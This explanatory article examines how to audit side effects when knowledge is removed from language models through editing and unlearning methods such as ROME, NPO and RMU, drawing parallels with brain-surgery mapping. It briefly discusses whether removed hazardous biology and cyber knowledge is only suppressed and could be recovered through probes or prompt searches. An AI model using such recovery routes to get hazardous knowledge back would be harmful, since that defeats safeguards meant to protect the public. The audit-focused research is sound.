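# Auditing the side effects of capability removal in AI models, with lessons from brain surgery

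## Removing part of a brain and removing part of what a model knows

Capability removal means changing a trained AI model so that it loses a chosen fact, body of knowledge or skill. Researchers and developers do this to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to honour a privacy request, for example, or to take out knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Removal can also make the model lose abilities that nobody meant to touch. This collateral damage is easy to miss when it is mostly limited to one kind of content or task. Neurosurgeons have long faced a similar problem, because the diseased tissue they cut out lies beside healthy tissue or runs through it. Over the decades they have developed ways to check what else the patient lost.

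### Why surgeons cut near working tissue

Gliomas are tumours that arise in the brain itself and have no clean edge. Tumour cells spread among working ones, often in regions that control movement or language, both in the cortex (the folded outer layer) and in the nerve fibres beneath it. *Technical Aspects of Motor and Language Mapping in Glioma Patients* (Al-Adli, Young and colleagues, 2023) reviews how surgeons deal with this. Patients tend to live longer when the surgeon removes more, sometimes even beyond the visible tumour. But the survival advantage disappears in patients who have a new neurological deficit after the operation, especially weakness down one side of the body. Deficits are also associated with medical complications, depression and a poorer quality of life. These are associations, and a badly placed tumour could cause both the deficit and the early death. They are still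 strong enough to have set the goal of the operation, which is to remove as much tumour as possible at the least possible risk to function. Surgeons call this maximal safe resection.

Epilepsy surgery involves the same tradeoff. When drugs do not control the seizures, a surgeon may remove the patch of brain where they start. That patch is often in the temporal lobe, which also supports memory and, usually on the left side, language. The seizures continue if the surgeon removes too little, but removing too much may leave a seizure-free patient unable to recall the names of familiar things.

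Surgeons try to avoid removing eloquent cortex, which is brain tissue whose removal causes a lasting loss of function such as speech or movement. Despite its name, it includes the strip of cortex that controls the hand as well as the language areas. Whether a region counts as eloquent depends on which effects someone looks for, so a region may seem dispensable only because nobody tested what it does. Surgeons locate eloquent tissue in each patient individually, chiefly by applying a small current to the exposed brain.

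### What the weights are, and who wants to change them

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic, multiplying and adding with numbers called weights, often billions of them. During training, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text. After each batch, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the weights slightly to lower the prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The model's activations are the results that pass from layer to layer while it processes a particular text. Unlike the weights, they change with every text.

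Training spreads what a model learns across weights that the model also uses for other predictions, and no engineer assigns a fact to a known location. A developer who wants to remove something therefore has no clear boundary to follow, and neither does a surgeon. Unlike the surgeon, though, the developer can go back to an exact copy of the original.

The reasons for removal are partly legal. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and copyright disputes such as the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) adds that developers may want to remove biased reasoning, toxic output and hidden backdoors. They may also want to remove hazardous knowledge, mainly in biology and computer security. Retraining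 a large model without the offending text costs far too much, so the methods described below are cheaper alternatives, which academic groups have mostly tested on openly available models.

### Overwriting a single fact

Model editing directly changes a few of a model's weights to alter one fact or a small set of facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), for edits such as changing where a model says the Space Needle is from Seattle to Paris. ROME works in four steps.

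1. Locate the fact. The researchers run the model on a prompt about the Space Needle and save all its activations. They run it again with random noise on the tokens of the name, so that the model tends to lose the answer "Seattle". Then they repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved activation, and note which restorations bring the answer back. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect ran through the layer's feed-forward module, a block of two weight matrices.
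2. Find the key. ROME treats the second of those matrices, $W$, as a lookup table that receives a key vector and returns a value vector. The key $k_*$ for the Space Needle is the vector that reaches $W$ at the end of the name, averaged over a set of random lead-in texts.
3. Find the value. An optimiser searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty holds steady the model's completions of "Space Needle is a", so that the thing remains a tower.
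4. Write the pair into the weights. A single formula gives the new matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a vector scaled so that the new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text and keeps the outputs for those other keys as close as possible to their original values.

ROME replaces a true fact with a false one rather than leaving a gap. Because $C$ weights other keys by how much they figure in the Wikipedia sample, the formula does little to protect content that rarely appears there. The first tests might not have caught the loss of such content. In one of them, Meng and colleagues used 10,000 records, each with the statement to be edited, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact. This test could reveal severe damage to the model but was poorly suited to finding a small, specific loss.

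### Training a model to forget

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge without retraining it from scratch. It normally uses two collections of text. The forget set holds the content the model should lose, and the retain set holds texts that keep other abilities in place while the weights move. With $\theta$ for the weights, most methods minimise a loss of the form

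$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The retain term is often the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, but it can also be a penalty on any drift from the original model's predictions for those texts. The number $\lambda$ sets how much retention counts against forgetting, so whoever chooses it faces the surgeon's trade-off. No value of $\lambda$ directly protects an ability that the retain set does not exercise.

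The methods differ mainly in the forget term. Gradient ascent is the oldest of the three in wide use and simply runs training backwards. If $y$ is a passage to forget and $x$ the text before it, then

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

and minimising this drives the probability of the passage towards zero. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used it without any retain term on models of 125 million to 2.7 billion weights, with erasure requests in mind. On nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks the larger models lost little or nothing, and some scores went up. Forgetting many passages at once, however, did substantial damage, which the group could reduce by working through them in smaller batches.

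Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) report a worse outcome in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They used a benchmark in which a model has to forget some of the biographies of 200 invented writers. When they trained the model with gradient ascent alone, its general performance soon fell to zero and it produced gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse and attribute it to the shape of the loss. The loss contains a logarithm, which has no lower bound, so training can always reduce it further, and the updates to the weights do not get smaller once the model has forgotten the passage.

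Their remedy, negative preference optimization or NPO, compares the model with its original self. Let $r$ be the probability the model now gives the passage, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The forget term becomes

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The gradient is the one from gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r$ is 1 and so is the multiplier. With $\beta = 1$, once the passage has become ten times less likely, the multiplier is down to about 0.18, and it goes on shrinking as the forgetting proceeds. Zhang and colleagues proved that collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent. With a retain term added, NPO gave reasonable results when forgetting half of the authors, where earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

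RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, leaves the output probabilities alone and disturbs the activations inside the model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. They pick a random direction $u$ once and keep it fixed. With $h_\theta(t)$ for the activation at token $t$ in a chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ for the same activation in the original model, the two terms are

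$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

the first over forget-set tokens and the second over retain-set tokens. The constant $c$ makes the misdirected activations large, so that later layers can do little with them. Training changes only three layers. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods.

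Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and security texts to use as the retain set, but found that RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because texts too close to the target retaught the model what it was supposed to lose. The drawback is that nothing in the loss protects neighbouring knowledge, the harmless material that shares words, concepts or subject matter with the target.

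The choice of direction $u$ can also have side effects. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random direction with one that separates true from false answers inside the model. This still removed hazardous knowledge, and in Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, it raised scores on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness by 6.6 points on average. When they unlearned by removing that direction from the activations, the same scores fell by 14 points. With a random direction, the scores barely changed. A removal aimed at biology and hacking can therefore make a model's answers to unrelated questions more or less truthful, depending on a technical choice that a developer might regard as arbitrary.

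### What one leading laboratory has reported

Commercial developers say little in public about removing skills from their own models. Anthropic is a partial exception. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The announcement named no method, which could have been unlearning, a change in what the model practised, or both. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's documentation, Zvi Mowshowitz judged its cyber ability similar to that of the previous model, Opus 4.6, and its general capabilities ahead. That pattern would result from a selective reduction, but also from a training run that happened to add little cyber ability. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the effort could separate the two explanations.

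Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and that any such skill probably came from general improvement. In a test that requires working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 still succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for the earlier Opus 4.8 and 221 for Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger and more restricted model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, the company presents the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as deliberate.

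Capability removal means taking away a skill that a model already has, which excludes leaving out training for a skill. Opus 5 may be weaker at attacks than it would have been with targeted training, but there was no earlier Opus 5 with that skill, so there is no loss to measure. The filters that Anthropic puts around Opus 5 block certain requests but leave the skill in the weights, so they don't remove it either.

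### Three questions for an audit

After a real removal, an auditor can test whether the targeted knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics, where guessing scores 25%. On the biology questions, the removal method RMU lowered the Zephyr model's score from 63.7% to 31.2%.

It is harder to tell whether the target knowledge can come back. Ren and colleagues report growing evidence that methods meant to erase knowledge often only suppress it, so the model still holds knowledge it no longer shows. They class RMU as a suppression method. Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge by training simple classifiers on the activations and by running an automated search for prompts that would elicit it. Both attempts largely failed, but Li and colleagues conceded that a method that changes three layers may obscure knowledge more than it removes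 it.

From here on, we focus on what else the model lost. Good answers to the other two questions don't settle this one, because a removal can eliminate its target permanently and still erase much of what the model knew about a neighbouring field. Li and colleagues saw something similar. Zephyr's overall score on MMLU, a broad exam across school and university subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Within that exam, its scores in college biology and college computer science held up, but its scores in virology and computer security fell steeply.

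Whether that drop counts as damage depends on what the model is compared with. Zhang and colleagues define the ideal result of unlearning as a model that never saw the forget set. A model that had never read the virology papers would also know less ordinary virology, so by their definition part of the drop could count as faithful forgetting. That definition suits privacy requests, which aim to undo the use of certain data, but it is a poor fit for hazardous knowledge. There the developer wants a model that still helps a medical student with viruses, so the comparison has to be with the model before the removal.

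## Why an average score can hold steady while one ability is lost

### A patient whose IQ went up

On 1 September 1953, the American neurosurgeon William Scoville operated on a 27-year-old factory worker whose epilepsy had left him unable to work despite drug treatment. Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes to 8 cm back from their tips, including much of the hippocampus on each side. The patient is known in the medical literature as H.M., and *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* gives his full name, Henry Molaison (1926–2008). His seizures became less disabling, and his family noticed no change in his personality.

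The psychologist Brenda Milner examined the patient H.M. on 26 April 1955. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, reported an IQ of 112 on the Wechsler-Bellevue Intelligence Scale, compared with 104 in August 1953, shortly before his operation. They thought his score might have risen because he was less drowsy. Further tests showed no problems with his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. On the Wechsler Memory Scale, however, his memory quotient was 67, where an average person scores about 100. He recalled little of a story or drawing even immediately afterwards, scored zero on the harder word pairs, and did not improve with practice.

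He gave the date as March 1953. He had talked to another doctor just before coming into the room but denied that anyone had spoken to him. At home he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day, and half an hour after lunch he could not remember having eaten. Scoville and Milner wrote that a casual observer would still have taken him for a fairly normal man.

H.M. could remember a three-digit number for several minutes if nothing distracted him, but he forgot it as soon as his attention shifted. His intelligence test drew on words and facts he had learned years earlier and on problems he could solve while looking at them. It never required him to recall something after doing another task, so his score could stay high however little he retained. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports that his IQ was 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71 or 72, and also describes deficits in his language.

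Two other patients in the 1957 report each had an IQ of 122. One had lost much of the hippocampus on both sides and had a memory quotient of 70. Scoville had stopped short of the hippocampus in the other patient, and her memory quotient was 125.

The lack of a memory test also had consequences for H.M. According to *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, a psychiatric patient, M.B., had a removal as extensive as his in December 1952. She became calmer and neater, and her carers considered her greatly improved. A psychologist discovered her severe memory loss only in November 1953, two months after H.M.'s operation.

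### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose that a share $f$ of the items in a test depends on a damaged ability, that the average score on those items falls by $d$, and that nothing else changes. Then

$$\text{drop in the overall average} = f \times d$$

For H.M.'s memory and the IQ test, $f$ was close to zero. In tests of language models, $f$ is more often small but positive, so the average falls, but too little to notice. If scores on the other items improve at the same time, the average can rise.

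Perplexity, the usual general measure of a language model, is an average of this kind. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives its fixed points. A model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1, and one that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability has a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary. A perplexity of 10 therefore corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

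Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, or an average loss of 2.303 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one). A removal damages its knowledge of one subject, which one token in 1,000 of the test text depends on. The loss on those tokens rises by 3 nats, so the probability the model assigns to them falls about twentyfold, for example from 60% to 3%. The model has largely lost the ability to predict them, but its average loss rises by only 0.001 × 3 = 0.003 nats, which raises its perplexity to $10 \times e^{0.003}$, or about 10.03.

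| Share of tokens affected | Rise in average loss (nats) | Perplexity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.003 | 10.03 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.03 | 10.30 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.3 | 13.50 |
| All | 3 | 201 |

Researchers still use perplexity to check unlearning. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) computes it on a general corpus such as WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to confirm that a model has kept its general language ability, and separately tests accuracy on neighbouring questions. *Compared to What?* (2026) accepts an unlearned model only if its perplexity is at most 1.2 times the starting value and it meets a further condition on retained material. A factor of 1.2 allows the average loss to rise by 0.18 nats. If the loss rose by 3 nats per affected token, as in the example, about 6% of the tokens could be affected before a model exceeded the limit. If only one token in 1,000 depended on the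 lost subject, the loss on those tokens would have to rise by 182 nats to reach the limit, which no realistic damage would produce.

An average score can also hide a loss when the model improves elsewhere. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to 7 bits each. Perplexity improved by 5.65%. Duan also tracked several thousand internal features, which are patterns in the activations identified by a separate network, and 18.7% of them no longer closely followed their original behaviour. This doesn't prove that the model lost an ability, and the study tested rounding rather than capability removal. But a perplexity improvement of that size could offset a 3-nat increase in loss on nearly 2% of the tokens.

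Benchmarks with many subjects dilute a loss in the same way. MMLU, the exam on which unlearning cut the Zephyr model's overall score by one point, has 57 subjects. If a model scores 60% in every subject and then loses one completely, it can only guess among four options in that subject and scores 25%. If every subject counts equally, the average falls by 35/57, or 0.6 points, to 59.4%. Zephyr's one-point drop could mean that every subject fell by a point, or that two subjects fell by 28 or 29 points each and the rest not at all. Only the scores for individual subjects could distinguish these cases. Because running the whole exam is slow, researchers sometimes leave out most subjects. One 2024 study of edited models, described next, used four of the 57, so $f$ was zero for the other 53.

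### What perplexity does catch

Perplexity is good at detecting broad damage. The best-known demonstration concerns ROME, the method that overwrites a single fact. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) made thousands of separate edits to three models, each on a fresh copy. They measured every copy's perplexity on 50 ordinary English sentences and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. A single edit caused a collapse in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B. The demonstration is now mainly of historical interest because the fault behind these collapses has a fix.

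The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to about 184,000, an average increase of 8.2 nats per token. Giving equal probability to every token in GPT-J's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 would have produced a better score. Accuracy fell from 75% to 52% on PIQA, a two-choice test about everyday physical tasks, and from 61% to zero on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

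The usual test for side effects, which checks whether an edit changes the answers to a few unrelated questions, did badly by comparison. One edit to GPT-2 XL passed this test perfectly but left the model with a perplexity of 6,275 and a PIQA score close to chance. Another edit failed the test but barely changed either measure. Yang and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had missed the collapses because they reported averages over many edits, which dilute the few ruined copies among the many sound ones, or tested only a sample. They recommended using perplexity to detect drastic changes, but did not claim that it could rank models by small differences.

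Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the collapses to a discrepancy between the method's published formula and its code. The size of a ROME update depends on a division by

$$k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*$$

where $k_*$ is the key for the edited subject, averaged over random lead-in texts. With the same key on both sides, this number is always positive. The original code used the averaged key on one side and the key from the bare prompt on the other. The product can then come close to zero, and dividing by it makes the change to the weights enormous. With the averaged key in both places, Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits in succession to GPT-J without a sudden collapse, though performance still declined gradually.

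*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting edits, reproduced the pattern by editing three new false facts into GPT-2 XL. Placing China in Antarctica raised perplexity about 50-fold, or 3.9 nats per token. Placing Sri Lanka south of Australia or making Paris the capital of Germany left perplexity almost unchanged. The difference fits the earlier finding that collapse occurs when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. With the corrected code, the China edit was also harmless by this measure.

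The steady perplexity after the Sri Lanka edit rules out a collapse. It gives very little evidence about whether the model can still locate India, because few sentences in a general sample depend on the geography of South Asia.

Perplexity also rises with milder damage, if the damage is widespread. In *Compared to What?*, NPO (the unlearning method that eases off as forgetting proceeds) and a variant of gradient ascent brought Qwen3's accuracy on the forget set below 15% only after perplexity had risen to between 1.23 and 1.4 times its starting value. The limit of 1.2 times correctly excluded those models.

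### Answers that change while accuracy holds

An average can also hold steady because new errors and new correct answers offset each other. This can happen when developers compress a model, usually by storing its weights with fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run without changing its behavior. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six compression schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

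Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly balance, even though a right answer on a four-option question can go wrong in three ways and a wrong one can be corrected in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Compression adds a little noise to the probabilities, which is more likely to change an answer when the margin is small. Margins tend to be smaller when models are wrong. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. Under one 4-bit scheme, 5.0% of that model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

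At those two rates, a model that had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly loses 30 right answers. Of its 400 wrong answers, 53 change, and if 40% of those become correct, the model gains 21 right answers. Its accuracy falls only from 60.0% to 59.1%, although 51 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Dutta and colleagues pointed out that the same cancellation affects perplexity. If the log probabilities of some tokens fall and those of others rise by the same total amount, the mean loss doesn't change. When they compared compressed models with the originals on Wikipedia text, the changes looked roughly symmetric.

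Flips show that a score can hold steady while many answers change, but a flip is not necessarily a loss. Dutta and colleagues call flips a warning that may or may not turn into visibly worse behaviour. As evidence of worse behaviour, they report that GPT-4, acting as judge, scored Llama 2 70B's conversations about 5% lower after most kinds of compression. They also found the model's answers poorer themselves, though they admit this is subjective. An auditor of capability removal is looking for a narrow deficit, where answers change mostly from right to wrong and in one area. Flips scattered at random across subjects would be a different kind of damage. An auditor can tell the two apart by keeping the individual answers from before and after the removal.

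*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about reasoning in models that discard part of their stored context to save memory. On hard mathematics problems, models using the best discarding methods still got many final answers right, but most of those answers came from invalid or incomplete reasoning. Accuracy collapsed on tasks where a model needed the discarded material to find the answer. A steady score was therefore weak evidence that a model was undamaged, although a fall in accuracy was good evidence of damage.

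Comparing the two models directly at each token can keep opposite changes from cancelling out. Dutta and colleagues suggested using Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, so changes in opposite directions add up. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested this on 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models. The same average KL corresponded to different numbers of changed decisions on different texts. On school mathematics problems, for instance, a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence, and fewer decisions changed than on ordinary prose. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, tracked changed decisions more closely. Its average was nearly equal to the share of tokens at which the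 model's first choice had changed, with a median ratio of 1.05. Averaging still dilutes rare changes, however. If a removal alters the model's predictions at only one token in 1,000, average total variation is at most 0.001, no matter how large the change at that token.

### Whether perplexity itself is at fault

Perplexity may well be a sound measure that people have been applying to the wrong text. In the worked example, perplexity measured on the affected tokens alone would rise about twentyfold, which would be hard to miss. Yang and colleagues already called the choice of text crucial. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) computed perplexity separately for passages at different distances from the forget set. It rose most in the passages closest to the set, and the falls in question-answering accuracy followed the same order.

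Other researchers have also stopped relying on a single average. *Paloma* (2023), a collection of test texts, divides English and code into 546 domains and reports a model's fit to each. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports, for each corpus, the ratio of perplexity after unlearning to perplexity before it. In long documents, most tokens are predictable from the few words before them, so perplexity over the whole document is a poor guide to whether a model has understood it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes LongPPL, a version of perplexity that counts only the tokens whose prediction depends on distant context and that tracks performance closely.

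Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, accept only part of this argument. They studied models that copy strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if a model from a broad class of language models confidently copies some endlessly extendable string, then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. For example, that string could be a row of zeros ending in a single one. If the model gives the final digit a probability of only 1%, the error adds 4.6 nats to the total loss, which raises the perplexity over 1,000 digits by less than half a percent. The group concedes that this result comes mainly from averaging.

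Their other objection would remain even for a single prediction. Perplexity rewards well-judged confidence as well as correctness. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence $c$ every time and is right in a share $a$ of cases. The logarithm of its perplexity is then

$$-a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c)$$

A model that is right 92% of the time with 99% confidence has a perplexity of 1.46. If a removal lowers both its accuracy and its confidence to 90%, its perplexity improves to 1.38. An auditor who looked only at perplexity would record a gain despite the two-point loss in accuracy, however well chosen the questions were. Perplexity would reveal a severe loss, rising to 3.33 if the model got only half the answers right at the same 90% confidence.

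The objection is largely right. A serious loss will show up in perplexity on text from the affected area, and an auditor who also scores the model's answers can catch smaller losses that a change in confidence might hide. The harder problem is choosing that text. H.M.'s doctors tested his memory after he had failed to recognise the hospital staff and could not find his way to the bathroom. A model with a narrow gap in its knowledge may give no such sign in ordinary use, and Su and colleagues cite earlier work in which broad benchmarks missed these "knowledge holes".

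## How surgeons map what must be spared

H.M.'s doctors learned what harm his operation had done only after they had removed the tissue. Surgeons who operate near language areas now test the tissue first. They use a technique called direct electrical stimulation, in which a small current briefly disrupts one spot on the exposed brain while the patient performs a task. If the patient cannot name a picture, but can again once the current stops, the surgeon concludes that naming depends on that spot and leaves it in place. The patient has to be awake, which is bearable because the brain itself does not feel pain.

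### An awake operation, step by step

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has refined the method over decades. *Intraoperative functional brain mapping for glioma surgery* (Chen, Bergsneider and colleagues, 2026) describes UCSF's present protocol, which starts with baseline testing. Before the operation, the patient names pictured objects, reads single words and makes up sentences. The team drops every item the patient finds difficult, so that an error during surgery is more likely to come from the electrical current than from the tumour. If a patient gets more than 35% of the names wrong, the team first gives drugs for two or three days to reduce brain swelling. If the patient's language does not improve, the team does not use the standard mapping.

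The patient sleeps while the surgeon opens the skull over the tumour and a little of the surrounding brain. The anaesthetist stops the sedatives at least 15 minutes before testing begins.

The surgeon then has to choose a current strong enough to disturb a working spot but not so strong that it sets off after-discharges, bursts of abnormal activity that continue after the current stops. After-discharges can cause errors unrelated to the spot under the probe, and they can turn into a seizure. At UCSF, surgeons start language mapping at 2 milliamperes (mA) and raise the current until it disrupts language, causes an after-discharge or reaches 4 mA. If it causes an after-discharge, they lower it by 1 mA. They keep iced salt solution ready to stop a seizure.

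The surgeon uses a two-pronged probe to stimulate sites about 1 cm apart for three or four seconds each, while the patient counts, names pictures or reads words aloud. A patient has speech arrest if they stop counting even though the current has not moved the muscles of the mouth. A patient who can still speak but cannot name the object has anomia, and one who cannot read the word has alexia. The surgeon tests each site three times, never twice in a row, and counts it as positive if the patient fails at least two of the tests.

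This rule keeps occasional slips from marking a site as positive. If a patient fails a single trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, then

$$P(\text{site counts as positive}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

A patient who gets 5% of items wrong without any current would produce a false positive at 0.7% of sites. At an error rate of 35%, that would rise to 28%, so it matters that the team drops the difficult items beforehand. If the current disrupts a necessary site on only half the trials, the same formula gives a 50% chance that the site will pass as negative.

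The surgeon marks positive sites with numbered tags and leaves a margin of tissue around each, traditionally 1 cm, though UCSF now accepts 5 to 10 mm. The surgeon then enters through negative cortex, alternating between cutting and stimulating, because the nerve fibres underneath can matter as much as the surface. For fibres that control movement, the current needed to produce a twitch also shows roughly how far away they are, about 1 mm for each mA. Chen and colleagues advise testing again after every 2 or 3 mm of tissue.

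### Results from 250 patients

*Functional Outcome after Language Mapping for Glioma Resection* (Sanai, Mirzadeh and Berger, 2008) reports on 250 consecutive glioma patients who had language mapping at UCSF between 1997 and 2005. Some language deficit was already present in 91 of them. The surgeons stimulated 3,281 sites, about 13 per patient. Stimulation disrupted language at 187 sites (5.7%), stopping speech at 82, blocking naming at 82 and blocking reading at 23. The surgeons found at least one such site in 145 patients (58%).

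One week after surgery, 35 patients had a new language deficit and another 21 had an existing deficit that had become worse, together 22.4% of the group. The share fell to 9.6% at one month and 2.4% at three months, and at six months 4 of the 243 surviving patients (1.6%) still had a deficit. The surgeons removed all the tumour visible on scans in about 60% of patients, a rate in line with other hospitals, so the low deficit rate is probably not the result of leaving more tumour behind.

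The 1.6% depends on how the team assessed patients. Two clinicians examined each patient separately after the operation, and the team used the worse result when they disagreed. But these clinicians were neurosurgeons and neuro-oncologists, whereas a neuropsychologist had done the testing before and during surgery. They tested counting, naming, reading, repeating sentences and writing. Sanai and colleagues noted milder problems, such as substituting a wrong word or sound, but did not classify them as aphasia, the general term for impaired language. A patient who spoke fluently but had become slow to find words could have passed.

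### Why a textbook atlas is not enough

UCSF's *Language centers revealed, brain surgery refined with new mapping* reports that language sites can differ by several centimetres from one patient to the next. Sanai and colleagues found speech sites well outside Broca's area, the region low in the left frontal lobe where textbooks place speech production. When the team combined all its frontal maps, stimulating even the square centimetre most often involved in speech arrest caused it only about 30% of the time. A surgeon who relied on an atlas with that spot labelled "speech" would often spare it unnecessarily, and could cut through an unlabelled speech site elsewhere.

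Healthy brains already differ in this way, and a tumour adds to the differences. It pushes tissue out of place, and as it grows, other regions can take over some of the affected tissue's functions. Since gliomas grow among working cells, a language site can lie inside the tumour.

Scans of the patient's brain help surgeons plan an operation but are not precise enough to guide the cutting. Chen and colleagues give a typical error of 12 to 19 mm for magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of active brain cells. That error is larger than the whole safety margin. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, located language cortex accurately in as few as 43% of patients in one study they cite.

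### Cutting where stimulation finds nothing

The epilepsy surgeons who developed language mapping opened a wide area of the skull and stimulated the cortex until they found a site where the current disrupted language, which they did in 95 to 100% of exposures. This positive site served as a control. Because it showed that the current was strong enough to disrupt language in that patient, a lack of effect at another site was evidence that language did not depend on that site.

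Sanai and colleagues dropped this requirement. They made smaller openings, and if every exposed site was negative, they removed the tumour without looking further for a positive one. This negative mapping spares the patient a larger wound and a longer time awake, but it relies entirely on inferring that tissue is safe to remove because stimulating it had no effect. An auditor who approves an edited language model after finding no loss reasons in much the same way.

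The study lets readers check that inference directly, because it reports what happened to patients with no positive site in a given lobe.

| Lobe | Patients mapped | Patients with no positive site | Language deficits in those patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 151 | 59 | 12 temporary, 1 permanent |
| Temporal | 186 | 129 | 12, of which 2 permanent |
| Parietal | 61 | 48 | 2, neither permanent |

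The rates of permanent deficit were 1.7% after negative frontal maps and 1.6% after negative temporal maps, close to the rate for the whole group, so a negative map did not guarantee safety. Many patients had more than one lobe mapped, so the three permanent deficits in the table might belong to only two people. Even so, at least two of the four patients with permanent deficits had a lobe where stimulation had found nothing. The absence of permanent deficits among the 48 patients with negative parietal maps is weak evidence of safety, because a group that size would still have none about one time in twenty if the true rate were 6%.

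A fifth of the patients whose frontal maps showed no language sites had temporary deficits after surgery, nearly the same rate as among all 250 patients. Swelling accounts for some of these deficits, but Sanai and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out having caused others by removing language sites their testing had missed.

In *Awake Glioma Surgery with Intraoperative Mapping*, Krašovec, Petovar and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which deficits worsened in 21% of patients with positive maps and 9% of those with negative maps. This difference shows little about how often a negative map is wrong, because a positive site means that language cortex lies close to the tumour, which makes the operation riskier to begin with.

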